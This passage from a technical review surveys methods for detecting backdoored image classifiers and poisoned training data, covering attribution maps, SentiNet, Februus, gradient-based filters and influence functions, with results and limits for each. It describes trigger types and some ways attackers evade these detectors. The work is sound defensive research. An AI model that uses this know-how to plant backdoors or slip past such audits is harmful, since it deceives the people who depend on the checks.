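1. For each class, compute a map on several clean images. The backward pass drops negative slopes, so that only contributions that raise the class's output remain.
2. Summarise each class's maps in three features.
3. Add the features with fixed weights and use the anomaly index, with the usual threshold of 2, to look for a class whose total is unusually low.

The features are as follows.

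- Sparseness is the sum of the map's absolute values, $\sum|M_{ij}|$. It is low if the map highlights little.
- Smoothness is the sum of the absolute values of the map's Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. It is low if the highlighted pixels form a compact block.
- Persistence turns each map into black and white with a threshold and counts the pixels on which the maps of different images disagree. It is low if the same place lights up every time.

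Smoothness can distinguish clustered pixels from scattered ones when their sparseness is the same. Four highlighted pixels, each with the value 1, have a sparseness of 4 whether they form a 2-by-2 square or are isolated from one another. With a Laplacian that uses the four nearest neighbours, the smoothness is 16 for the square and 32 for the isolated pixels.

The formulas for sparseness and persistence each have a weakness. Unless all maps have a common scale, a class with weak slopes everywhere can have as low a sparseness as a class with one strong spot. For persistence, Huang and colleagues combine the black-and-white maps with the exclusive-or operation, which works for two images. With three, a pixel that equals 1 in every map gives $1\oplus1\oplus1=1$, so the formula counts it as a disagreement even though all the maps agree.

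NeuronInspect was tested on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The MNIST test used one clean network, with an index of 1.77, and four backdoored ones, with patches from 1 by 1 to 4 by 4 pixels and indices from 3.64 to 6.67. The GTSRB test used one clean network, with an index of 1.34, and 20 backdoored ones, which covered two patterns, two corners and five patch sizes. NeuronInspect identified only the correct target class in all 20, with indices from 3.04 to 4.03.

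Neural Cleanse did about as well as NeuronInspect on patches up to 10 by 10 pixels, flagging only the target class in 11 of 12 networks. It did this in none of the eight networks with patches of 12 by 12 or 14 by 14. NeuronInspect was also faster, taking 54 seconds per traffic-sign network compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse.

These results are less general than 24 out of 24 suggests. Every MNIST backdoor had class 5 as its target, and every GTSRB backdoor had class 20. There were only two clean networks, far too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and one came close to the threshold. The feature weights also differed between datasets (0.1, 1 and 1 for MNIST; 1, 1 and 10 for GTSRB), and Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose them.

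The choice of weights matters because no single feature was enough. In a GTSRB network where the combined index was 4.03, sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, so neither would have detected the backdoor. Persistence alone gave 2.9 but also flagged two classes that the attacker had not targeted. Someone with a new kind of classifier would have to set the weights without knowing which class the attacker chose.

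Each patch also stayed in one corner, and persistence depends on a fixed location. If the attacker had put the patch in a different place in every poisoned image, the network would have learned to respond to it anywhere, and the maps would be less likely to highlight the same location.

### Judging an image by its most important region

When a suspect image is available, an attribution map can locate the trigger directly in it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find the region that dominates the network's decision, then tests whether that region has the same effect on other images.

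1. Classify the image and compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class. Keep the region where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum.
2. Cut the image into segments, classify each of them, and pick the two most confident classes other than the predicted one. Subtract their maps from the region. On a face with a trigger beside it, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
3. Paste the remaining region onto about 100 clean images and count how many the network now assigns to the predicted class.
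4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that onto the clean images, and record the network's average confidence.
5. Flag the image if its two numbers lie outside the range that clean images produce.

The fourth step controls for the size of the region. A large piece of an ordinary photograph changes many predictions by covering what is underneath, so noise of the same shape also changes them and lowers the classifier's confidence. A trigger changes predictions even though noise in its place has little effect.

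Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a face-recognition network with a backdoor. The trigger worked on 368 of 400 images. SentiNet caught 365 of those and flagged one of 400 clean images. It did less well on the road-sign network from *BadNets*, where the trigger was a yellow flower. There it caught 114 of the 134 successful attacks and flagged 19 of 145 clean stop signs, a false alarm rate of 13%. Chou and colleagues attributed the difference to the resolution of the Grad-CAM grid, which was 12 by 12 for the road-sign network and 16 by 16 for the face network. With the coarser grid, the regions included more of the surroundings.

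SentiNet also detects adversarial patches, so an alarm does not show that the network has a backdoor. Chou and colleagues also ran it on an ordinary ImageNet network, using a printed patch that makes unmodified networks classify images as a toaster. SentiNet detected 333 of the 338 successful attacks. Detecting both kinds of attack is useful for someone guarding a camera, but an auditor would have to work out which kind caused the alarm.

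An attacker can also try to manipulate the attribution map. In experiments with Grad-CAM, attackers who made faint changes across the whole image could produce almost any map they wanted. When they could change only one region, the highlighted area stayed near that region, and weakening the highlighting also made the patch less effective. The attackers in these experiments changed only the image. A backdoor attacker often controls the training too, and could train the network to produce misleading maps.

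*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs every image without testing it first. It finds the important region with Grad-CAM, replaces it with a grey box, and uses a generative network to fill in what was probably there. The suspect classifier then classifies only the repaired image. This suits a self-driving car, which has to react even to a suspicious-looking sign. Filling in the region is necessary because removing it alone lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

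The main setting is how much of the map to remove. Doan and colleagues remove as much as they can while accuracy on clean held-out images drops by less than 2%, so the defender can choose this setting without knowing the trigger.

| Dataset | Attack success rate, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
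| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The triggers were flowers, sticky notes, flag badges and a facial tattoo, all compact objects. Februus was weaker when the trigger worked mainly on 50 source classes out of 170 in the face network. One pass reduced the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and Doan and colleagues could lower it further only by reducing accuracy. This is probably because such a network has to recognise the person as well as the trigger, so the map spreads over both and less of it falls on the trigger.

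### Sixteen tools on known triggers

The evaluations of SentiNet and Februus test the whole system, whose performance depends only partly on the attribution map. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the maps directly by planting known triggers in an ImageNet classifier and checking whether attribution tools highlighted them.

The classifier was a ResNet50 that Casper and colleagues trained for two more epochs on partly poisoned data. It had twelve backdoors, but the attribution test used only the four with patch triggers: a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, about 8% of the area, and appeared in one of every 3,000 training images. They varied each patch's colours, added noise, put it in a random place, and blurred its edges so that the network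 could not simply learn to detect a sharp border. The four triggers had attack success rates of 92% to 98%. They also planted the same patches in a VGG19.

Researchers ran 16 attribution tools from Captum, a software library, on 100 images containing a trigger. Ten of the tools use gradients, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel-level map. The other six change parts of the image and record how the output changes.

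The score was the Pearson correlation between the map and a mask with ones on the trigger and zeros elsewhere:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

where $m_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $g_i$ is the mask's, and the bars denote averages. Suppose that an image has 100 pixels and the trigger covers 8 of them. A map that highlights exactly those 8 scores 1. If it highlights only 4 of them and nothing else, it scores 0.69, and if it highlights all 8 and 16 others equally strongly, it scores 0.52.

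The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. If an attribution method locates the trigger no better than this baseline, it gives the user no information about the backdoor beyond what the image alone provides.

Most tools failed to beat the edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which uses no gradients, beat it consistently. Occlusion slides a square over the image and records how much the output changes when each part is covered. Five other tools were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but only one of them, the plain gradient, uses gradients. The other nine gradient-based tools, including integrated gradients, did no better than the edge detector. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and combinations of several features.

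The scoring may have underrated some of the tools. Integrated gradients can give a pixel a negative score. If half the trigger's pixels score +1, the other half −1 and the rest of the image 0, the correlation is zero, even though the map highlights only the trigger. Captum gives plain gradients as absolute values by default, which may partly explain why they did better.

The result is also consistent with Februus. Casper and colleagues did not test ordinary Grad-CAM, which Februus and SentiNet use. Februus only needs to cover enough of the trigger to disable it, and a blurry map that includes some of the surroundings can do that even if its correlation is mediocre. Someone who wants to know what the trigger looks like needs a sharper map.

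### An auditor without triggered images

Casper and colleagues gave the tools a large advantage by putting a trigger in every test image. An auditor who has only a downloaded model and clean photographs has no such images. An attribution map scores the pixels of a single image, so it cannot show a trigger that the image doesn't contain. At best, it can show that an empty corner affects the classification more than it should, which is what NeuronInspect tries to detect.

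An auditor who had a triggered image would hardly need the map. One of the backdoors makes the network classify a wallet with a green star on it as an orangutan. Anyone who noticed this mistake could look at the picture and suspect the star. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that studying how the network handles the available data may be just as informative as using attribution tools.

The failure is more informative than success would have been, because tools that cannot highlight a trigger in an image that contains it are unlikely to help when no triggered image is available. Good scores would only have shown that the tools help someone who already has such an image. That would still be useful for checking incoming images or training data, which may include triggered or poisoned images.

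For comparison, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers without needing any triggered images. For each method, they showed the pictures to 100 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best single method adjusts the internal activations of an image generator until its pictures fool the network. People shown its pictures chose correctly 47% of the time on average across all twelve backdoors, compared with 49% when people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

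TABOR, a version of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the trigger, reached only 18%, with 12%, 15%, 4% and 47% on the four patches. This is a poor result for trigger inversion on large photographs. However, these figures measure whether people recognise the trigger, and a method can detect a backdoor without producing a faithful copy of it.

### Triggers that have no location

SentiNet and Februus rely on the trigger being confined to one part of the image. A blended trigger covers the whole image, so a map that correctly highlights it will cover most of the image. SentiNet would then paste almost an entire image over another one, which changes the prediction whether or not there is a trigger, and Februus would have to repaint nearly the whole image.

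A warping trigger is harder to isolate because it bends the edges of the object itself, such as a dog or a traffic sign. To locate the trigger, the attribution map must highlight those edges, and cutting them out removes the object too.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for detectors that look for unusually concentrated attention, a measure of which parts of an image a network relies on. Unlike blended triggers, patches concentrate attention in a small area. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that two attention-based defences for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, work well only for patches. The paper also cites newer attacks that evade such defences.

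In one apparent exception, Huang and colleagues gave a traffic-sign network a translucent trigger that covered the whole image, and NeuronInspect still found the target class, with an index of 2.24 compared with 1.44 for Neural Cleanse. Persistence could explain this, since a fixed pattern affects the same pixels every time even if it is neither sparse nor compact. But the result comes from a single network, and its index was lower than that of any network with a patch trigger.

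BackdoorIDS tests how the network's internal summary of an image, called the embedding, changes as more of the image is covered. It doesn't use gradients or try to locate the trigger. While a trigger is active, it almost completely determines the embedding, so covering other parts of the image changes little. Once enough of the trigger is covered, it stops working and the embedding changes abruptly. A clean image's embedding should change gradually.

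1. Divide the image into 256 squares and cover them one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are covered.
2. Compute the embedding after each step.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a fixed factor to get a radius.
4. Group the embeddings with a clustering algorithm that uses this radius. Flag the image if they form more than one group.

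Huang, Li and colleagues tested the method on encoders whose embeddings other programs use. It caught 97% of images with a blended trigger, and between 83% and 96% in four tests with patch triggers. None of the five tests used a warping trigger.

BackdoorIDS also wrongly flags 17% to 28% of clean images. In the blended test, where 5% of the images carried the trigger, fewer than one in five flagged images would be real attacks. The 83% detection rate slightly understates its performance, because only about half of the triggered images it missed in that test activated the backdoor.

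### Attributions compared with activations

A trigger that has no location in the picture may still have a visible effect inside the network. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared two ways of looking for such effects in an experiment it describes as exploratory. The experiment used adversarial images, not backdoors.

The first detector used activations. It recorded the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a layer's activations on trusted images, and scored a new image with activations $a$ by its Mahalanobis distance:

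$$d(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

This is the distance from the mean, counted in units of how much trusted images normally vary in each direction. The other detector used attribution patching, which estimates how the output $f$ would change if some activations took their average value. Instead of running the network again, it uses the gradient:

$$\Delta f\approx(\mu-a)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

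An image then gets a high score if the estimated effects are unusual, even when the activations are not.

On a standard classifier, the activation detector had an AUC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, while the attribution detector's accuracy varied greatly between layers. On a robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial images, the activation detector did no better than chance, and the attribution detector did slightly better than chance at nearly every layer. That advantage is too small for practical use, and because EleutherAI tested only one classifier of each kind, it could be specific to these two networks. EleutherAI also didn't try adversarial images designed to evade the detectors.

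### Adversarial steps from clean and triggered images

Karayalçin and colleagues' March 2026 paper adds evidence from pixel gradients, though it contains no attribution maps. Earlier work had found that adversarial examples for backdoored convolutional networks tend to be classified as the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether this also holds for vision transformers, using projected gradient descent and changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

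When the adversarial images were made from clean images, the pattern mostly disappeared if there were many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an even spread would put 1% of the adversarial images in the target class. The actual share was 0.2% for a blended trigger and under 1% for a patch designed to excite particular neurons. For a warp and for an ordinary patch, the share reached about 5% when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, but other classes had similar shares. The target class stood out most for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the results were closer to the earlier work.

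Knowing each trigger, they then compared its effect inside the network with that of the adversarial changes. For images that ended up in the target class, the two effects were similar in the middle layers for the warp and BPP, but not for the ordinary patch. This makes sense because a search limited to small changes in each pixel can imitate a faint trigger more easily than a visible one. Attribution maps, by contrast, are better suited to visible triggers than faint ones.

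Starting from triggered images gave a clearer result. After 15 steps, between 19% and 48% of the CIFAR-100 images returned to their original class, compared with about 1% if they had spread evenly across the classes. The changes also pushed the network's late activations strongly against the direction of the trigger's effect, even for many images that ended up in some other class. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers needed more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one. Counting the steps could therefore help check incoming images, including those with blended or warped triggers, but like SentiNet, this method needs a triggered image.

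## Finding poisoned images by their gradients

A developer who has the training set can search it for poisoned images without waiting for a triggered image to arrive. To do this, the developer trains a network on the suspect data, computes a gradient for every image, and looks for images whose gradients differ from those of the rest of their class. Researchers have tried this with gradients with respect to either the pixels or the activations. A third approach uses weight gradients to compare incoming images with trusted ones.

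### A shared signal in the pixel gradients

*Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method relies on neurons like those Gu and colleagues found in their street-sign network, which pass the gradient only when the trigger is present. Chan and Ong expect these neurons to have large weights, since they must outweigh the evidence for the image's true class. A poisoned image should therefore have large gradients at the trigger's pixels.

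Noise hides these slopes in any single image, so the method combines all the images of a class. Chan and Ong model the gradient $z$ of an image with the target class's label as

$$z=\theta\mu+g$$

where $\mu$ is the "poison signal", $g$ is random noise, and $\theta$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned and the noise has variance $\eta$ in every direction, then

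$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]=\varepsilon\,\mu\mu^{\top}+\eta I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the gradients are most spread out around zero, and it points along $\mu$.

For two-pixel images with a signal $\mu=(2,0)$ and noise of variance $\eta=0.1$, the eigenvalues are 0.5 for the trigger pixel's direction and 0.1 for the other if 10% of the images are poisoned. If only 1% are poisoned, they are 0.14 and 0.1, and the defender needs many more images to tell the two directions apart.

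The filter has five steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Compute the pixel gradient of every image in the target class and scale it to length 1.
3. Find the direction $v$ with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Compute $t=z\cdot v$ for each image. Clean images should have values near zero, and poisoned ones should not.
5. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to these values and remove the images in the smaller group.

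Chan and Ong tested this on CIFAR-10 with nine pairs of source and target classes and two triggers for each pair, a photograph mixed in at 20% strength and a single coloured pixel. In each of the 18 attacks, they put the trigger on 500 of the 5,000 source-class images (1% of the training set) and gave them the target label.

When the attack used a mixed-in photograph to make the classifier label cats as dogs, the method caught 473 of the 500 poisoned images and removed about 30 of the 5,000 real dog images. Across all 18 attacks, it caught between 84% and 100% of the poisoned images and removed at most 3.2% of the clean images in the target class. Activation clustering, an older method that splits a class into two groups by its activations, caught fewer than half of the poisoned images in four of the nine attacks that used a photograph.

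The direction $v$ also resembles the trigger in position and shape, so the defender gets a rough picture of the trigger without searching for it. To repair the network, Chan and Ong added the signal to images of the other classes, gave the poisoned images the source class's label and retrained for one epoch. Accuracy on triggered source-class images rose from at most 17% to at least 81%, while accuracy on clean images fell by no more than one percentage point.

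### Naming the target and source classes

A defender doesn't normally know the target class, so Chan and Ong split every class into two groups in the same way and measure the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is roughly how far the values in one group would have to move to match the other. The two groups should be similar in a clean class and distinct in the target class. The class with the largest distance is the suspected target if that distance exceeds the average of the others by a chosen factor.

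To find the source class, the defender recomputes the gradients of the suspected poisoned images, using each of the other classes in turn as the label in the loss. The trigger moves these images from the source class to the target class, so the gradients should concentrate on the trigger's pixels when the label is the source class. That label should give the largest average value of $t$.

The filter works much better when the source class is known. In the attack that used a photograph to make the classifier label cars as dogs, the filter caught 62% of the poisoned images and removed 15% of the clean ones when it computed gradients with the target label. With the source label, it caught 94% and removed 0.4%. The results above for the 18 attacks all use the source label.

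Chan and Ong identified both classes correctly in all 18 attacks, but they nearly got this same attack from cars to dogs wrong. The Wasserstein distance was 0.00365 for dogs and 0.00360 for cars. The dogs' distance was only 1.4 times the average of the other nine classes. If we leave out the dogs, the cars' distance is 1.5 times the average of the remaining eight, so a factor low enough to detect this backdoor could easily flag a clean dataset too. In the other 17 attacks, the target's distance was more than ten times the average of the other classes in 15 cases, and 2.4 and 5 times the average in the other two.

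 All 18 datasets were poisoned, so the experiments do not provide a false alarm rate for clean ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

Chan and Ong also prove a bound on the number of errors. For a class with $N$ images of $n$ pixel values each, and for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$N_{\text{error}}\le c_2N\delta\left(\frac{1}{\lVert\mu\rVert}+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon\lVert\mu\rVert^3}\right)$$

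with a probability of at least

$$1-2n\exp\left(-c_1N\delta^2\,\frac{\varepsilon\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\eta}{1+\varepsilon\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\eta}\right)$$

The theorem shows that errors should become rarer when there are more images, a larger share of them are poisoned, or the signal is stronger. A defender cannot use it to calculate an error rate, because it does not give values for the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

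The bound depends on three assumptions:

- Every poisoned image has the same signal $\mu$ in its gradient.
- The noise is Gaussian, averages zero, is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on whether the image is poisoned.
- Every gradient has length 1.

A fixed patch or blended picture may roughly satisfy the first assumption, but a warp or a sample-specific trigger probably won't. The second assumption is doubtful for photographs because the slopes of neighbouring pixels are often related.

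The assumptions also contradict one another. If clean gradients are pure noise of length 1, adding an independent signal makes the poisoned gradients longer on average, so they can all have length 1 only if the signal is zero. The proof also treats each image's value of $t$ as equal to its group's average, which ignores any overlap between the groups. The theorem helps explain why the method can work, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

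### Angles between activation gradients

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need a fixed pattern of pixels. A backdoored network tends to give clean and poisoned images of the target class similar activations, although the images look very different. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the gradients with respect to those activations should point in different directions.

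At a layer whose feature maps each have $H$ by $W$ positions, the activation gradient of an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial h_{:,i,j}}$$

where $f_y$ is the output for class $y$ before the softmax and $h_{:,i,j}$ contains the activations of all the feature maps at one position. The result has one number per feature map. Grad-CAM uses the same averages as its weights, but here the defender compares them between images instead of drawing a map.

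The defender chooses one trusted image $x_0$ from the class and computes the angle between its gradient and that of every other image:

$$\cos\theta_0(x)=\frac{g(x)\cdot g(x_0)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x_0)\rVert}$$

Yuan and colleagues call the distribution of these angles the gradient circular distribution. It is narrow for a clean class and wide for the target class, where the clean and poisoned images form separate groups.

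To measure this, the method finds the image $x_*$ with the largest angle, computes every image's angle $\theta_*$ to that image as well, and combines the two:

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\cos\theta_0(x_i)-\cos\theta_*(x_i)\big)^2}$$

If all the gradients lie within a few degrees of each other, both cosines are close to 1 and $\rho$ is close to 0. If the clean gradients point the same way as the reference and the poisoned ones are at right angles to it, every difference is 1 or −1, so $\rho$ is 1. In this idealised case, the share of poisoned images doesn't affect $\rho$. A single poisoned image could give the class a high score, but so could a single image mislabelled by accident.

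The full method works as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute $\rho$ for every class at every layer.
2. Convert the values at each layer into anomaly indices and use the layer with the highest one. Any class with an index of at least $e^2$, about 7.4, is a suspected target.
3. If no class stands out, suspect every class whose $\rho$ exceeds 0.3. This covers attacks in which every class is a target.
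4. Within each suspected class, remove the images closest to $x_*$, find the new farthest image and repeat until none are left.
5. Go back to the round in which the distribution of scores had settled, and treat the images removed by then as poisoned.

The fourth step uses a closeness score,

$$s(x)=\frac{1-\cos\theta_*(x)}{\big(1-\cos\theta_*(x)\big)+\big(1-\cos\theta_0(x)\big)}$$

and removes images that score below 0.05. An image 10° from the reference and 80° from $x_*$ scores 0.98 and stays. An image at right angles to the reference goes only if it is within about 19° of $x_*$. Each round therefore removes a fairly narrow group, which is why the method needs several rounds.

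The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned, or 5% in the clean-label attacks. SCAn, the detector Tang and colleagues proposed in *Demon in the Variant*, uses activations.

| Attack | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Caught by SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.1% | 0.03% | 96.0% |
| Blended | 99.98% | 0.02% | 99.6% |
| Warp | 97.8% | 0.31% | 87.4% |
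| Sample-specific noise | 99.6% | 0.04% | 97.3% |
| Different pattern for each image | 88.3% | 1.13% | 99.2% |
| Clean-label, fixed waves (SIG) | 100% | 0.04% | 99.5% |
| Clean-label, sample-specific (CTRL) | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Patch, every class a target | 97.3% | 0.02% | 0% |

Across the 12 attacks in this experiment, the method caught an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, or roughly 80 of 45,000. SCAn did better in two rows of the table but missed some attacks completely. With a VGG19 network, Yuan and colleagues' method caught about as many poisoned images but flagged 1.9% of the clean ones. For the patch attack, it flagged 6.9% of the clean images, or about 3,100.

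Yuan and colleagues also retrained networks on the filtered data. The attack success rate was below 5% for eight of nine attacks and 9.7% for the other. The patch result is surprising because the success rate was only 1.4% even though the filter left about 500 poisoned images in the data. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 75 poisoned images. Perhaps the filter mostly missed images in which the trigger had little effect on the network.

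### Influence functions

Someone checking incoming images may not have the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead uses a small set of trusted images and tests whether they can account for the network's output on a new image. If that output depends on the same weights as the outputs on trusted images, the new image is probably normal. The output on a triggered image may depend on different weights, even if the network gives it the same label as the trusted images.

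They measure this with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a quantity, such as the loss on one image, would change if another image counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{IF}(z_i,\phi)=-\nabla_w\phi(w^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z_i;w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the list of trained weights, $\ell(z_i;w)$ is the loss on training image $z_i$, and $\phi$ is the quantity of interest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

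For a network with one weight, suppose $H=2$, the slope of the training image's loss is 4 and the slope of $\phi$ is 3. The influence is $-3\times4/2=-6$, so increasing the training image's weight in the total loss by 0.01 would lower $\phi$ by about 0.06. If the slopes had opposite signs, $\phi$ would rise instead.

Real networks have far too many weights for this calculation, and their Hessians generally have no inverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore use a recent alternative that replaces the formula with a covariance:

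$$\text{BIF}(z_i,\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i;w),\,\phi(w)\big]$$

The covariance is over many slightly different versions of the network, with weights drawn from around $w^*$. If the losses on two images rise and fall together as the weights change, the two images depend on the same weights.

### Comparing losses as the weights change

To draw the weights, the method starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

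$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss $L_B$ on a batch of $m$ clean images from a set of $n$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The second term, with strength $\gamma$, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The last term adds random noise $\xi_t$, because without it the weights would settle and there would be nothing to compare. The step size is $\epsilon$.

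The defender then does the following.

1. Record the network's original prediction for each trusted image and each incoming one, and use it as the label. This is necessary because nobody knows the true class of an incoming image.
2. Take 2,000 steps and record the loss on every image at each step, discarding the first 250.
3. Compute the correlation between the losses of the incoming image and those of each trusted image.
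4. Combine the correlations into one score, for instance by averaging them within each class and taking the highest average. Flag the image if the score is low.

Suppose the losses on a trusted photograph of a plane are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four draws. A clean photograph of another plane has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, so its correlation with the trusted photograph is 1. A triggered image that the network also labels as a plane has losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so its correlation is 0.

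Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect low correlations because a backdoor must not disturb the network's normal predictions. The backdoor should therefore rely mostly on flat directions, in which changing the weights has little effect on the loss on clean images. They checked this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the Hessian. The 208 most sharply curved directions contained 90% of the squared length of clean images' gradients, but it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% for triggered images. Their mathematical condition for successful detection requires a value above 1, and this network reached 1.15. These results support the explanation, but only for one small network design and one blended trigger.

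### The defence effectiveness rating

The main experiments use a rating that also allows comparison with methods that repair the network:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 99% to 5% and clean accuracy from 94% to 91%, its rating is $(0.94-0.03+1)/2=0.955$. Doing nothing earns 0.5. For a detector, Lyons Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean image as an error and a rejected triggered image as a failed attack.

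Their best method for judging images one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best defence. The average covers 25 of the 28 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. A useless defence gets 0.5, so the gap is bigger than it looks. The fall in attack success rate minus the fall in accuracy averaged 86 percentage points for the new method and 67 for the runner-up, STRIP. STRIP mixes an incoming image with clean ones and checks how much the prediction varies. All the attacks had the same target class, and the detection thresholds were chosen to give the highest rating on the test images.

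The method's advantage also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.938 and ANP, a defence that prunes neurons, averaged 0.931. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method's rating was 0.914, compared with 0.863 for STRIP and 0.593 for ANP.

The choice of score can matter even more. The 0.93 came from a version that uses concordance correlation instead of ordinary correlation. Concordance correlation also falls when one image's losses are higher or more variable than the other's. For a blended trigger on traffic signs, a plain average of correlations scored 0.996 and the highest class average scored 0.704. Both scored 0.5, no better than no defence, against the attack that reduces colour levels on Tiny ImageNet. The concordance version never fell below 0.76, so it seems the safest choice when the attack is unknown.

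A defender who can wait and examine many incoming images together can do better still. Comparing the images with each other as well as with the trusted set raised the average rating to 0.97, probably because triggered images have similar losses and form groups of their own.

### When very few images are poisoned

The three methods have different requirements, and so they fail under different conditions.

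| | Pixel gradients | Activation gradients | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Trusted images | None | At least one per class | Usually thousands in the tests |
| Must identify the target class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest poisoned share in the detection tests | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Chan and Ong's signal is harder to separate from the noise when a smaller share of the training images is poisoned. They also tried attacks with half as many poisoned images, but reported only how well the repaired networks performed, not how many of those images they found. Yuan and colleagues' method still caught around 90% of the poisoned images in most attacks that poisoned 0.5% of the training set, which is 250 images in CIFAR-10. Turner and colleagues' attack with 75 images poisoned only 0.15% of the training set.

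When only 0.1% of images were poisoned, the rating of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' defence dropped to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated. With so few poisoned images, some backdoors barely work, and a defence cannot lower an already low attack success rate by much. If that rate starts at 30%, even a perfect defence gets only 0.65.

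### Clean-label attacks

A clean-label attack has no source class, so it lacks one of the clues that Chan and Ong use. All 18 of the attacks they tested used false labels. Yuan and colleagues caught nearly all the poisoned images in the two clean-label attacks in the table. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' concordance version had a rating of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 against one of these attacks, SIG.

Yuan and colleagues also designed a clean-label attack against their own method by blending a faint trigger into images of the target class. With a trigger strength of 0.3, the attack success rate was 88%, but the target class's anomaly index was only 3.4. The method therefore didn't flag the class and detected none of the poisoned images.

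Using the 200 farthest images instead of the single farthest raised the index to 8.5, and the method then caught 99.96% of the poisoned images. At a strength of 0.2, where the attack worked 51% of the time, the same change raised the share caught from 0% to 99.5%, but the method also flagged 11% of the clean images. That is more images than the target class contains, so the method apparently flagged images from other classes as well.

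### Missing or contaminated trusted images

Only Chan and Ong's method works without trusted images. Without them, it has to treat the smaller group in the target class as the poisoned one. If an attacker poisoned more than half of the class, the filter would remove the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

Yuan and colleagues normally used ten trusted images per class. With one per class, their method still caught over 90% of the poisoned images in many attacks, although more trusted images reduced false alarms. Trusted images of the same classes from a different collection also worked.

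On CIFAR-10, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 2,500 trusted images for comparison and another 2,500 to guide the sampling. With only 50 comparison images, the AUC for a blended trigger was still 0.988. When 5% of the comparison images carried the same trigger as the incoming ones, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that uses the highest class average. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, because images with that trigger depend on other weights.

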